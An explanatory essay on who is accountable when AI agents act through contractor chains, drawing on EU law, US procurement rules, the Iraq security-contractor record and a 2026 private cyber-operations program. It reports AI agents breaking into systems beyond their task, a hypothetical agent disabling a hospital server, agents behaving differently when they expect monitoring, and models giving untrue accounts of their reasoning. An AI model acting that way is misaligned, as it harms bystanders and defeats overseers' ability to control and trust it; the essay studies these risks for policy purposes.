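# Keeping AI agents accountable when they are deployed through contractors and subcontractors

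## The companies behind an AI agent, and why security contractors are a guide

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Usage of the term varies, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* reports broad agreement that an agent takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it. A person sets the goal and the agent works out the steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this "solution autonomy", as distinct from the "goal autonomy" that stays with the human user. The paper adds that an agent can call on other AI systems for help and deal directly with outside systems, for instance to make payments.

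Several companies often stand between the people who want work done and the AI agent that does it. Accountability means that an injured person or a public authority can identify who was responsible, make them explain, and make them pay, stop or face punishment. Each extra contract makes this harder. The United States learned this in Iraq and Afghanistan, where it paid private companies to guard people, buildings and convoys. Its experience there is the closest precedent for AI agents deployed through contractors.

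### Who does what

Suppose a US federal agency hires a company to find and patch the flaws in its software. The agency, which commissions the work, is the client, and the company that holds the contract with it is the prime contractor. The prime contractor buys an agent from an integrator, a company that builds a model into an agent with tools and access. The model comes from a developer, the company that trained it. A small subcontractor, the operator, runs the agent at night. One night the agent leaves its assigned systems and disables a hospital's booking server, and the hospital loses $10 million. The hospital has no contract with any of the five organisations.

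The case is invented, but the behaviour is plausible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reed and colleagues cite this as conduct that would be criminal if a human did it.

Client, prime contractor, integrator, operator and developer are roles, and one company can fill several. A large developer may sell and host a finished agent, which makes it the integrator and operator too. A prime contractor with good engineers may build its own agent on a rented model. The chain can also be longer than the hospital's, with several integrators working in sequence or in parallel. The developer may never deal with the client directly, as when Anthropic's model Claude reached the US military through the software company Palantir.

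European Union law uses different names for the same companies. Article 3 of the AI Act, its main statute on AI, defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. (The Act also uses the word "operator", but as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others.) The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the integrator is the provider of the agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the model and the agent are regulated separately, so two companies can owe different duties for what looks to the customer like one product.

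The deployer is harder to identify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used, with or without technical control. A company remains the deployer when contractors run the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. But a company that only commissions an advertisement, and has no say in whether or how the advertising agency uses AI, is not a deployer.

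Suppose the hospital chain had served a ministry in an EU country. The prime contractor would be the most likely deployer, because it chose the agent and the subcontractor runs it on the prime contractor's behalf. The ministry would probably be a deployer too if it chose the agent and set the terms of its use, but if it asked only for patched software, its position would be much like the advertiser's. This result is awkward because a client could avoid a deployer's duties by taking no interest in how the work gets done. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission wrote them for the Act's transparency rules, so the Court of Justice may interpret "deployer" differently.

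A company can also change roles by repurposing a product. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an amended rule under which a company that adapts someone else's system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The original provider must then help, including by disclosing the system's known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the system should not be adapted in that way. The paper also points out that the Act mostly misses the makers of the tools that agents use, who are often neither model providers nor system providers.

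### Identify, explain, pay

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only supplying information. On that view, a company that publishes its AI agent's logs is being transparent, which is useful, but publication alone does not hold the company to account.

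All of this assumes that the forum knows who the actor is. Bovens treats identifying the actor as a separate difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. One remedy Bovens describes is to hold the whole organisation accountable instead of looking for the guilty official. That works fairly well inside a single company, but when five organisations are involved, an outsider faces the same difficulty in telling which organisation did what. The hospital's engineers might trace the intrusion to a rented server, and the server to the subcontractor, and still not know that an integrator had built the agent or that a federal agency had ordered the work.

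Another remedy is to hold the top of the hierarchy responsible for everyone below it, which in contracting means the prime contractor. This helps the client and the victim, who then have only one party to pursue. Reed and colleagues object to putting the full burden on any one party, because that party becomes liable for matters it could neither know about nor control. They would keep the regulated business that uses the AI as the main responsible party and hold the companies further up the chain responsible according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. In practice the two positions may lead to similar results, because a prime contractor that pays the hospital first can try to recover the money from the others afterwards, if its contracts allow that and the others can pay.

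Explanation fails for a different reason, which is that no one in the chain has all the relevant information. Developers know the limits of their models but not how customers will use them. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where the harm happens, though Reed and colleagues observe that they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. The business that uses the agent understands its own operations best but may know nothing about failure modes that others found earlier. Suppliers keep some of what they know about risks confidential, and sometimes they never realise that they have created a risk. Sometimes the risk arises only when one company's component is combined with another's, so there was nothing to disclose before the agent went live. Asking the agent doesn't solve the problem either, because a model will produce a plausible account of its reasoning on request,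 but the account need not be true.

If the hospital wins a judgment against a small subcontractor, it can collect only what the subcontractor's assets and insurance cover, which may be far less than $10 million. The agency can end the prime contractor's contract, which might be a real punishment, but the hospital gets nothing from it. Even if the hospital were in Europe, the AI Act would not help it directly. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the Act gives private persons no right to sue, so enforcement is left almost entirely to public authorities, and an injured party has to seek compensation under other laws.

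### Contract, tort and the independent contractor

Those other laws come mainly in two kinds, and the first is contract law. A contract is a set of promises that a court will enforce between the people who made them. In general, only the parties can sue on it or owe anything under it, a limit that lawyers call privity. The agency can sue the prime contractor for breaking its promises, and the prime contractor can sue the integrator, but the agency ordinarily cannot sue the integrator over a promise the integrator made to the prime contractor. Courts make exceptions, chiefly where the parties meant an outsider to have rights under the contract, but a hospital that the parties did not have in mind will rarely qualify.

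Tort law covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue without a contract. The most common tort is negligence. The hospital would have to prove that a company owed it a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused a loss of a kind the company could have foreseen.

AI defendants will probably argue hardest that the harm was unforeseeable. Reed and colleagues write that responsibility for a human agent or a machine is not absolute, but depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst for the view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent or explainable. The hospital can reasonably reply that courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, and that it is easy to foresee that an agent with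 the power to change software may change the wrong software. A harder obstacle is that many American courts will not compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases where nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. The outcome could then depend on whether a disabled server counts as damaged property.

Liability also depends on whether the work was done by an employee or an independent contractor. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A business that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. The main test is control. An employer can direct how the work is done, while an independent contractor chooses its own methods and answers for the result. There are exceptions here too, for example where the hirer chose a contractor carelessly, kept control over the dangerous part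 of the job, or had a duty that the law does not let it hand over. So if a night-shift technician at the subcontractor gave the agent the wrong password, the subcontractor is liable for the technician, but the prime contractor may well not be liable for the subcontractor. Had the prime contractor employed the technician, the hospital could have sued a company with more money. Every additional contract can limit who is liable in this way, whether or not anyone planned it.

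### The record in Iraq and Afghanistan

Private security contractors are companies paid to provide guards, interrogators or similar services, often in a war zone. *The Department of Defense's Use of Private Security Contractors* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) lists their armed work as guarding fixed sites, protecting convoys, escorting travellers and providing bodyguards for senior officials. Some also ran operations centres, analysed intelligence, negotiated over hostages and trained local forces.

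Security contractors were part of a much larger hired workforce. In mid-2010, the Defense Department had 207,600 contractor personnel of all kinds and 175,000 troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Department of Defense Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* (Schwartz, 2010). Security personnel peaked at over 15,000 in Iraq in 2009 and over 28,000 in Afghanistan in 2012. *Department of Defense Contractor and Troop Levels in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Peters, 2021) still counted 4,164 in Afghanistan in late 2020.

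The government hired security contractors for reasons that anyone buying an AI agent today would recognize. Contractors were quick to bring in and easy to let go, had skills that the agencies lacked, could cost less than permanent staff, and freed soldiers for other work. Officials told the Congressional Research Service that neither the Defense Department nor the State Department could carry out its mission without them. A client that depends this heavily on a contractor cannot very credibly threaten to fire it.

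The client also knew little about its contractors. The Defense Department began to collect figures on its security contractors only in the second half of 2007, more than four years after the invasion of Iraq. When one quarterly count in 2009 showed a 19% increase in armed contractors, the department attributed part of the increase to its improved ability to count subcontractors, which means some of those armed people had already been there, uncounted. Bamigboye, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Mercenaries, Private Security, and the Civilian Cost of Outsourced Coercion*, argues that layers of contracts made it hard to establish who had authorised or controlled an activity when harm occurred. This is an essayist's judgement, not a measurement, but the department's difficulty in counting subcontractors is consistent with it.

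The record on security contractors is useful because it shows which remedies the government tried and how long they took, which nobody can yet see for AI agents. Congress ordered rules on screening guards, tracking weapons and reporting shootings, and later had the Defense Department look into industry standards. The killings at Nisour Square and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib led to court cases that went on for years. However, the record leans towards scandal. Congress gave security contractors more attention than the far more numerous other contractors, largely because of well-publicised shootings, and much less was written about the guards who did their jobs without incident.

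### Where the comparison breaks down

The threat of prison can deter a security guard, but an AI agent has no legal personality, so no court can try it, and it has no wages or liberty to lose. Any deterrence has to work on the people and companies around it. Monitoring can still affect what an agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. This is a problem for clients, because good conduct in a supervised trial is then weak evidence of how the agent will behave unsupervised.

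A security company that hired one reckless guard could dismiss him, but a flaw in an AI agent is repeated in every copy. If the integrator in the hospital case sold the same agent to two hundred customers, all two hundred networks probably have the same flaw. A repair can be copied just as widely, whereas retraining one guard does not retrain the others. Agents can also cause harm by interacting. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, consider platforms where thousands of agents deal with one another and pick up strategies as they go, and accept that it may be impossible to trace a resulting harm to any one person's choices. They still think someone can be held responsible, because whoever runs the platform chose to allow unmoderated interaction, and a court can judge whether that choice showed reasonable care, as it would any other safety decision.

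An AI agent's speed weakens the kind of supervision contracting officers are used to. An official in Baghdad could read a report about a shooting and pull a team off the road before the next convoy. An agent can run a long series of commands before a technician finishes reading the first alert, and the hospital's bookings can be down for hours before anyone at the agency arrives in the morning. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the fact stops working as a way to manage risk, though it can still help settle who pays.

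The last difference, which has no real counterpart among guards, is that a model's developer may be able to alter it or cut off access remotely while an agent that depends on it is working. European law already makes use of this power. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can in some circumstances ask third parties to block the connections through which customers reach it. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download cannot alter or disable the copies on other people's machines. Where a developer does have this power, it may have no contract with the client and may never have heard of the hospital. Using the power could also stop every other customer's agent, and a developer that changes the model after an accident may leave investigators unable to run the version that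 caused it.

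## Deciding what may be contracted out, and to whom

Before a client signs a contract, it has to decide whether an outside company should do the work and which companies may compete for it. A government can forbid outsourcing a task, license the companies that do it, rely on an industry body to certify them, or leave the decision to each buyer. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States mostly left the decision to the buyers, then added other controls after the scandals. In August 2026 it tried a mixture of these approaches for a new kind of contractor, companies that break into the computers of foreign criminals. The published rules do not stop those companies from using AI agents.

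### Work reserved for officials

A ban on contracting out certain work is attractive because it leaves the agency no contractor to supervise. US law has a general ban. A 1998 statute defines an "inherently governmental function" as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. *Inherently Governmental Functions* (2026), a subpart of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal purchasing rulebook, forbids agencies to contract out such functions. It gives twenty examples, including the direct conduct of criminal investigations, commanding troops, directing intelligence operations and awarding contracts. It also lists nineteen kinds of work that agencies may generally buy, including prisoner detention and "non-military national security details". Bodyguard work for diplomats in Baghdad was probably permitted.

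The test behind the lists is more useful for AI agents than the lists are. Under the regulation, permitted work can come close to being inherently governmental because of how the contractor does it or how the agency manages it. An official who sends the contracting officer a description of the work must include a written determination that none of it is inherently governmental. That determination depends largely on how far the arrangement restricts officials' discretion, decisions and accountability.

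Patching software raises no difficulty, so the agency in the hospital example could buy the work. But suppose it also bought an agent's help in scoring the bids. Contractors may evaluate proposals, but only officials may vote on who wins. An official who approves the agent's ranking every time still votes but no longer decides who wins. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) cites research in which people tended to trust AI recommendations over human judgement even when they knew the AI might be wrong.

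The rule also has gaps when applied to software. It covers contracts for services, so an agency that buys an agent as a product and runs it with its own staff may fall outside it, even if the agent makes the same decisions a contractor would have. The written determination accompanies the description of the work or a change to it. An integrator can give an agent new tools in a routine update without changing the contract, so the update may not lead to a new determination.

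The government is rewriting the rule through what it calls the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul, which Executive Order 14275 began in 2025. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes agencies applying the new text through temporary deviations while formal rulemaking continues. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7* has required defense contracting officers to use the new version of Part 7, the part to which the subpart belongs, since February 1, 2026. The law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* reports that the proposed permanent rules also cover Part 7. The codified regulation still contained the full ban in March 2026.

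A side-by-side comparison that Schwabe (2025) published shows that the overhaul drops the section requiring written acquisition plans to address what consideration the agency had given to inherently governmental functions. The new text tells planners to follow their own agency's procedures and cover whatever is relevant. The overhaul can't amend the 1998 statute, so its definition of these functions remains. But if an agency's procedures don't cover them, an auditor may later find no plan showing that anyone considered them.

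Congress can also forbid contracting out particular tasks. In 2009, more than five years after the abuse at Abu Ghraib became public, it barred the Defense Department from using contractors to interrogate detainees, though it let the department waive the ban for short periods. Goodwin and Salem want similar legislation for AI, barring contractors from supplying systems with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance capabilities. They cite as precedent a 2018 law restricting federal purchases from certain Chinese companies, which agencies put into effect through rulemaking with public comment. They also want the civil service to build its own AI tools. A ban is hard to keep otherwise, because an agency that cannot do the work itself will ask for waivers.

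### What the United Nations draft would forbid

A United Nations working group is negotiating an instrument on private military and security companies. Lubin, in *AI Broke the Code*, describes how successive drafts have narrowed the list of work that states may not contract out. The revised fourth draft, from March 2025, prohibits contracting out combat operations, detention and interrogation. Earlier drafts called the forbidden work "inherently state functions" and also included intelligence collection, police powers and the transfer of military knowledge.

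States may find the March 2025 draft's shorter list easier to accept, but it leaves out the work that AI agents are most likely to do. An agent can search foreign networks for months and compile files on the people who use them, and the earlier drafts would have kept that work in public hands. The March 2025 draft is stricter than American rules on detaining prisoners, which the US regulation generally lets agencies contract out, but AI agents do not do that work. The draft is not binding. Lubin's larger complaint is that governments now discuss how to regulate outsourced security work without first asking whether companies should do it.

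### Licences and certificates

Licensing allows only companies that a public authority has approved, and can later exclude, to do the work. Unlike a contract, a licence requirement applies whoever the client is. *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (Deibert, 2026) describes Dark Matter, a firm in the United Arab Emirates that employed former contractors of the National Security Agency and the CIA and reportedly targeted American citizens. The client government had no reason to complain, but US prosecutors could still act, partly because three of the people involved had provided "defense services" to a foreign government without a licence. All three entered deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors hold off as long as the defendants meet certain conditions.

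A government can also publish a list of companies it will not deal with. Deibert describes how the Biden administration sanctioned several spyware makers and in 2023 stopped federal agencies from buying spyware from firms whose products had been used in human rights abuses or posed a security risk. Such lists work only while the government supports them. Deibert expects pressure to lift the sanctions if Washington starts buying offensive hacking from private firms, because the sanctioned companies have the skills it would need.

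With AI agents, it is hard to decide what to license. A regulator can check an operator's staff, finances and security, but the operator may pass and then install an agent whose underlying model changes the following month. In the hospital example, the agency could license the night-time operator and still learn almost nothing about the agent that the integrator built. Licensing every company in the chain would solve this, but it would cause delay and favour large firms with compliance departments.

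Certification moves the checking from the state to an industry body. The best-known scheme for security companies is the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers of November 2010. It followed the Montreux Document, in which governments set out their own legal duties. The Code's seventy provisions cover subjects such as the use of force, detention and incident reporting. Governments, companies and civil society groups jointly run the Association that oversees it.

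A company that wants certification hires an independent auditor to check it against a recognised industry standard, then gives the Association more information, mainly about human rights. The Association monitors its members through their own reports and through field visits. Anyone who says a member harmed them by breaking the Code can complain. The Association usually directs the complaint to the company's own grievance procedure first and looks into it further if that procedure seems unfair or ineffective. The heaviest penalties it can impose on a company are suspension and expulsion.

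That leaves it weak as a forum. Lubin notes that the Association has no power to subpoena evidence from companies. It also cannot issue binding rulings on disputes, and it depends on states to bring its standards into national law. According to Lubin, the number of participating states and companies has fallen significantly. The Association's only sanction matters to a company only if its customers insist on membership, and a company can avoid the sanction by leaving.

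Lubin still defends the Code as one of the few surviving examples of governments, companies and civil society making rules together, and thinks the method could be applied to other security technologies. This is a fair defence of the Code as a place to work out standards, but it does not show that the standards changed how companies behaved, which is what a person harmed by a member company would want to know.

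Lubin's most useful point for AI agents is that a duty about how software is used comes too late. By the time anyone uses the software, its makers have already made thousands of design decisions that determine what it will do and whether anyone can audit or restrain it. Article 25 of the Code requires companies to take reasonable steps to ensure that nobody uses their goods and services to violate human rights law or the law of war. Lubin argues that the Code should also impose duties on how companies design and train their systems. In the hospital example, the most important decision may have been the integrator's choice to give the agent a password that worked outside its assigned systems, which the integrator could have made a year before the federal agency advertised the contract.

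Such duties would bind an integrator only if the Code covered integrators, and at present it may not. Lubin finds the Code's definition of security services too closely tied to the physical presence of armed people and would define these services by their effects instead, which could bring in cloud providers and cybersecurity firms. This broader definition would also make the Association responsible for judging software, which takes different skills from judging whether guards are properly trained to use their weapons.

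### Leaving it to the buyer

The argument for letting the buyer decide is that the buyer knows the job. An agency can set limits that suit the task and revise them when the technology changes, while a statute about AI agents may be out of date before an agency has written the rules to apply it. Commercial clients mostly set their own limits already.

Goodwin and Salem think this gives procurement too much power. Their example is the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Goodwin and Salem, the obstacle to the autonomous weapons was Anthropic's resolve rather than any law or oversight body. Even readers who like that result may be uneasy that it depended on a negotiation between a supplier and a customer.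 If Anthropic had been more accommodating, the public might not have heard about it.

They also argue that Blackwater's guards in Iraq worked within fairly well-defined limits, whereas agencies buy AI systems as general-purpose "intelligence" and then keep finding new uses for them. This slightly overstates how well Blackwater was constrained, since its limits did not prevent the Nisour Square killings. But the expansion they describe is real. Giving an existing agent another task costs almost nothing, while an agency that wanted more guards had to pay for them.

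A buyer may not know which developer's AI it is using. Goodwin and Salem point out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all offer Claude inside products that federal agencies use widely. Code written with Claude's help also looks like any other code. An agency that decided to exclude one developer would therefore struggle to tell whether it had succeeded.

### Private companies in offensive cyber operations

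The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, sets up a program that lets vetted American companies act against foreign criminal groups online. They may take part in "cyber surveillance operations" (secretly entering computers to gather information) and "cyber effects operations" (disrupting or destroying systems and data). The earlier United Nations drafts would have allowed only states to conduct such surveillance.

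This work would ordinarily be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and the program relies on treating a company's work as part of that activity. Cooper and Chertoff note in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (2026) that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a private company working for the government.

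To take part, a company must pass vetting and sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. It can then collect leads from other businesses and public agencies and use them to propose operations. Two directors, one from each department, review every proposal, and the company may not act until it has their written approval and direction. The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments evaluate each company at least once a year and may require it to put up a bond of $1 million or more, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) calls this a contractor program and points out that the memorandum never defines the "non-compliance" that would cost a company its bond.

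It is not clear who would carry out the operations. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the directors' power covers operations "by personnel of their respective departments", which suggests that officials would act and companies would only support them. Other passages describe the companies as conducting operations themselves. The answer affects whether the program respects the ban on outsourcing inherently governmental work, a ban the memorandum does not mention. If federal staff run each operation with a company's tools, the program is close to an ordinary support contract. But if a company's agent chooses each step inside a foreign network, it is hard to say that officials are conducting the investigation.

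The memorandum's public text does not mention subcontractors. It requires companies to disclose their agreements with the businesses and agencies that give them leads, but not with their software suppliers. A participating company could therefore rent a model from one developer and buy an agent from an integrator without telling the government, unless the contract, the operating procedures or the classified annex required disclosure.

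Nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents either, as Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out. The law firm Crowell's *License to Hack?* (2026) reads the memorandum as encouraging automation, which slightly overstates it, since the passage concerns automation to streamline the program itself. But Crowell rightly warns that an agent makes an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits, and can exceed them faster than a supervisor can react.

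A variation on the hospital example shows who would bear the loss. Suppose a criminal gang has hijacked the hospital's booking server and routes the gang's own traffic through it, as criminals routinely do with other people's machines. A participating company's agent has approval to disable the gang's servers abroad, and it disables the hospital's as well. Once the company discovers this, it must stop, limit what it does with any data it took, and notify the coordination centre that runs the program. The centre then notifies the Justice Department. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the hospital.

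The hospital's $10 million loss is ten times the minimum bond, and the memorandum does not direct forfeited bonds to victims. It also creates no right to sue, though it leaves existing rights in place, and Crowell concludes that companies have no shield against civil claims for damage to bystanders. Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that gets past its limits is by definition operating outside government supervision, which could expose the company to significant liability. But the hospital would need to know whom to sue, and that may be hard to find out when the government has classified some of the rules and has good reason to keep its operations quiet.

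### The argument over the program

Supporters argue that the government lacks the capacity to do this work alone. Uren (2026), in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea*, calls the plan surprisingly measured. According to Hardy's summary, Uren reasons that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups and that the National Security Agency and Cyber Command have other priorities, so many criminals have little to fear from any of them. Shah and Harding, in the CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, cite estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. They add that companies have long sold the government offensive tools and access, and that the program could open this market to small firms. The government once gave much the same reasons for hiring armed guards. These are good reasons to want help, but they give little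 indication of whether the government can supervise the contractors it hires.

Some opponents object to the source of the authority. The Constitution gives Congress the power to issue letters of marque, which once licensed private ships to attack an enemy's vessels. Aspen Digital published an argument that the White House has rebuilt this system of licence, rules and bond without asking Congress. According to Hardy, a bill from Senator Mike Lee that would have used Congress's power was making no progress when the memorandum appeared.

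Others worry about the choice of targets. The memorandum excludes only groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, and a group counts as neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that works part-time for a foreign intelligence service would therefore remain a lawful target. Shah and Harding overstate the exclusion when they say that the memorandum forbids operations against state-associated groups. They also warn that sorting criminals from state hackers could take months of intelligence work. The default rule avoids that delay, but it gives companies an incentive to know as little as possible about a target's links to a state, as a critic named Ottenheimer told CyberScoop.

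Deibert, who founded the Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, made the broadest case against private offensive operations in April, before the memorandum existed. Military commanders must notify Congress of offensive operations, but company executives have no such duty, and Congress might need subpoenas to question them. Private firms also leak. Hackers exposed the client list of the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in 2015, and a breach in 2024 revealed the targets of iSoon, a subcontractor to China's Ministry of State Security. Requiring written approval from named officials partly answers the objection about oversight, because Congress can call them to testify. But the only regular report the memorandum orders goes to two White House officials, and the first is not due until February 2027.

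Hardy's doubts are more practical. The firms with the best people may stay away because the program offers companies legal risk and no obvious income. The directors had until October 11 to produce operating procedures. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still working to fill the program's leadership positions and had not resolved how to pay or protect the companies.

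Shah and Harding would begin with a small pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, and would give companies a list of permitted targets. They also want Congress to grant participants blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. This protection would attract companies, but if it covered civil suits, a bystander like the hospital would have to bear its own losses during the year when mistakes are most likely, unless Congress set up a compensation fund.

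The proposals in *AI-Cyber Operations* deal with agents directly. The government would test each AI system on simulated networks before using it, senior officials would certify it as fit, and Congress would be notified of every certification decision, including refusals. The list of targets would be narrower than for other operations, and the penalties for negligence would be heavier. Companies would need live monitoring, a means of shutting the agent down and logs that nobody can alter. The shutdown controls must be built in before testing begins, so they amount to the design-stage duties that Lubin wants in the Code. A participating company can promise these controls in its contract, but if it rents the model and buys the agent, it will depend for them on a developer and an integrator that have made no promises to the government.

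## Knowing every company in the chain

A client that has chosen a suitable company still has to find out which other companies will be involved. It knows the company it pays and may know some of that company's suppliers, but it can rarely see much further. Researchers call this limit the accountability horizon, which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes as companies' limited view of the chain beyond the partners they have contracts with. Developers have the same difficulty looking down the chain towards clients.

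A client usually has no right to question its supplier's supplier, and many companies treat their list of suppliers as a trade secret. The chain can also change while the agent is working, because an AI service may use different outside services for different tasks. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent might even recruit untrustworthy sub-agents. In that case, a company may join the chain without anyone having decided to hire it.

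Instructions get lost in the same way. Companies steer a model with system prompts, which are standing instructions given to it before the user types anything. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt and see only that one, even though all the prompts affect the model together. In the hospital example, the developer, the integrator and the operator may each have written sensible instructions that conflicted when combined, without anyone having read all three sets.

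### What public documents reveal

Cen and colleagues tested how much of the AI industry an outsider can reconstruct. They started with 36 large model providers and searched Google for news of their deals in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read the pages and extracted each relationship between two organisations, such as one supplying a model to another or investing in it. They built a network from more than 13,000 documents and dropped organisations that rarely appeared, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. Of 50 entries they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources they could not check, and one wrongly listed an established deal as proposed.

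In this network, the best-connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the ties between companies and about 85% of the ties that concern models. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. Cen and colleagues ranked the larger organisations by their position in the supply of models, and found that the US military was furthest from the source and federal agencies were nearly as far.

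A federal client can therefore often guess which few developers might have built the model it uses, but it is harder to guess which companies sit between them. According to the dataset, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger model, so an IBM client may not know whose model handled a particular request.

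Public documents will not show every company behind a particular agent. The dataset leaves out private deals, and about 80% of its ties, counted month by month, each rest on a single document. Coverage is best around the large developers, because the search began with them, and is probably weaker among small subcontractors. An agency could use the data to check which developers its integrator has announced deals with, but not to find out who would be running the agent at a given time.

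### Whose contract was it?

On March 31, 2004, attackers ambushed and killed four Blackwater guards in the Iraqi city of Fallujah. The guards were escorting three trucks for ESS Support Services Worldwide, a caterer that ran dining halls for the troops. News media worldwide published photographs of the bodies, and within days the US military began a major offensive against the city. After an attack this prominent, the Army should have been able to trace the subcontract the guards were working under, even if it could trace no others in Iraq.

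The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Private Military Contractors in Iraq* (2007), a report by the majority's staff, describes the contracts. The four men were independent contractors working for Blackwater. Blackwater worked for a Kuwaiti company, Regency Hotel & Hospital Company, which supplied security to ESS. ESS worked for two prime contractors: KBR, which held the Army's main contract for supporting troops, and Fluor, which held a similar contract with the Air Force. Four companies were therefore between the guards and the government, whichever prime contractor was involved.

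The guards' cost rose at each step and became harder for the government to see. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Additional Information for Hearing on Private Security Contractors* (2007), Blackwater paid its guards $500 a day and charged between $815 and $1,075 for them. Regency then charged ESS between $1,100 and $1,500. ESS included that expense in the fixed price of its services and did not list security separately on its invoices, so the Army paid for guards as part of the price of meals.

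Tina Ballard, an Army procurement official, explained part of the difficulty at a February 2007 hearing, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Iraqi Reconstruction* (2007). She said that under a competitive fixed-price contract, the purchasing rules barred the Army from obtaining cost data from the prime contractor, and the prime contractor from obtaining it from the subcontractor. The rule has a sensible purpose, since fixed prices protect a buyer from overruns, but it also removed the paperwork most likely to show that a catering contract included armed men.

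In November 2004, Representative Henry Waxman asked the Army about security subcontractors under KBR's contract. The Defense Department did not reply until July 2006, when the Secretary of the Army wrote, incorrectly, that KBR knew of no subcontractor using armed private guards under the contract. He added that KBR had asked ESS, and that ESS was unaware of any work by Blackwater under the contract. Documents that ESS later gave to the committee's staff showed that ESS had used private guards under the contract and that KBR had been told. The Army did not learn that ESS had hired Blackwater through Regency until January 30, 2007, 34 months after the killings.

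Even that did not settle whose contract the men had died under. Blackwater at first believed the contract was KBR's. ESS told the committee's staff in November 2006 that it was Fluor's, and Fluor denied it. When the hearing opened, almost three years after the ambush, the Defense Department had no independent information to resolve the dispute.

The Army asked the right question but relied on an answer relayed by companies that had a stake in it. The contract restricted the carrying of weapons, and Ballard said the Army would try to recover any money KBR had spent on guards in breach of it. KBR argued that the restriction did not apply to subcontractors, so it may have had an innocent explanation. Still, a client that asks its prime contractor whether any subcontractor is breaking the rules should also want to see the subcontracts.

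The same confusion affected the mission itself. ESS's director of contracting testified that the company relied only on Regency to say what equipment and routes were safe. The day before the ambush, Blackwater's operations manager in Baghdad emailed his superiors that he needed vehicles, radios, weapons and ammunition. A senior colleague replied that the vehicles and radios were Regency's responsibility. Control Risks Group, the British firm that Blackwater was replacing, had twice refused to escort three empty flatbed trucks to Fallujah and, according to its incident report, told Blackwater why. Blackwater's lawyer maintained that the team had suitable equipment for the threat as people then understood it.

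Some Blackwater employees also described instructions to stall over the vehicles. If Regency failed to meet its contract, ESS might hire Blackwater directly. A company in the middle of a chain therefore has good reason to keep its customer and its supplier apart. A client that wants the name of every company in the chain should expect resistance.

The guards' families knew the least about the chain of companies. The mother of one of the dead men had tried to work it out from newspapers, reading almost every article about Blackwater that she could find. When a congressman asked her about the contracts, she mistakenly put Regency above ESS. The Army had also failed to establish the chain, even from its own contracts.

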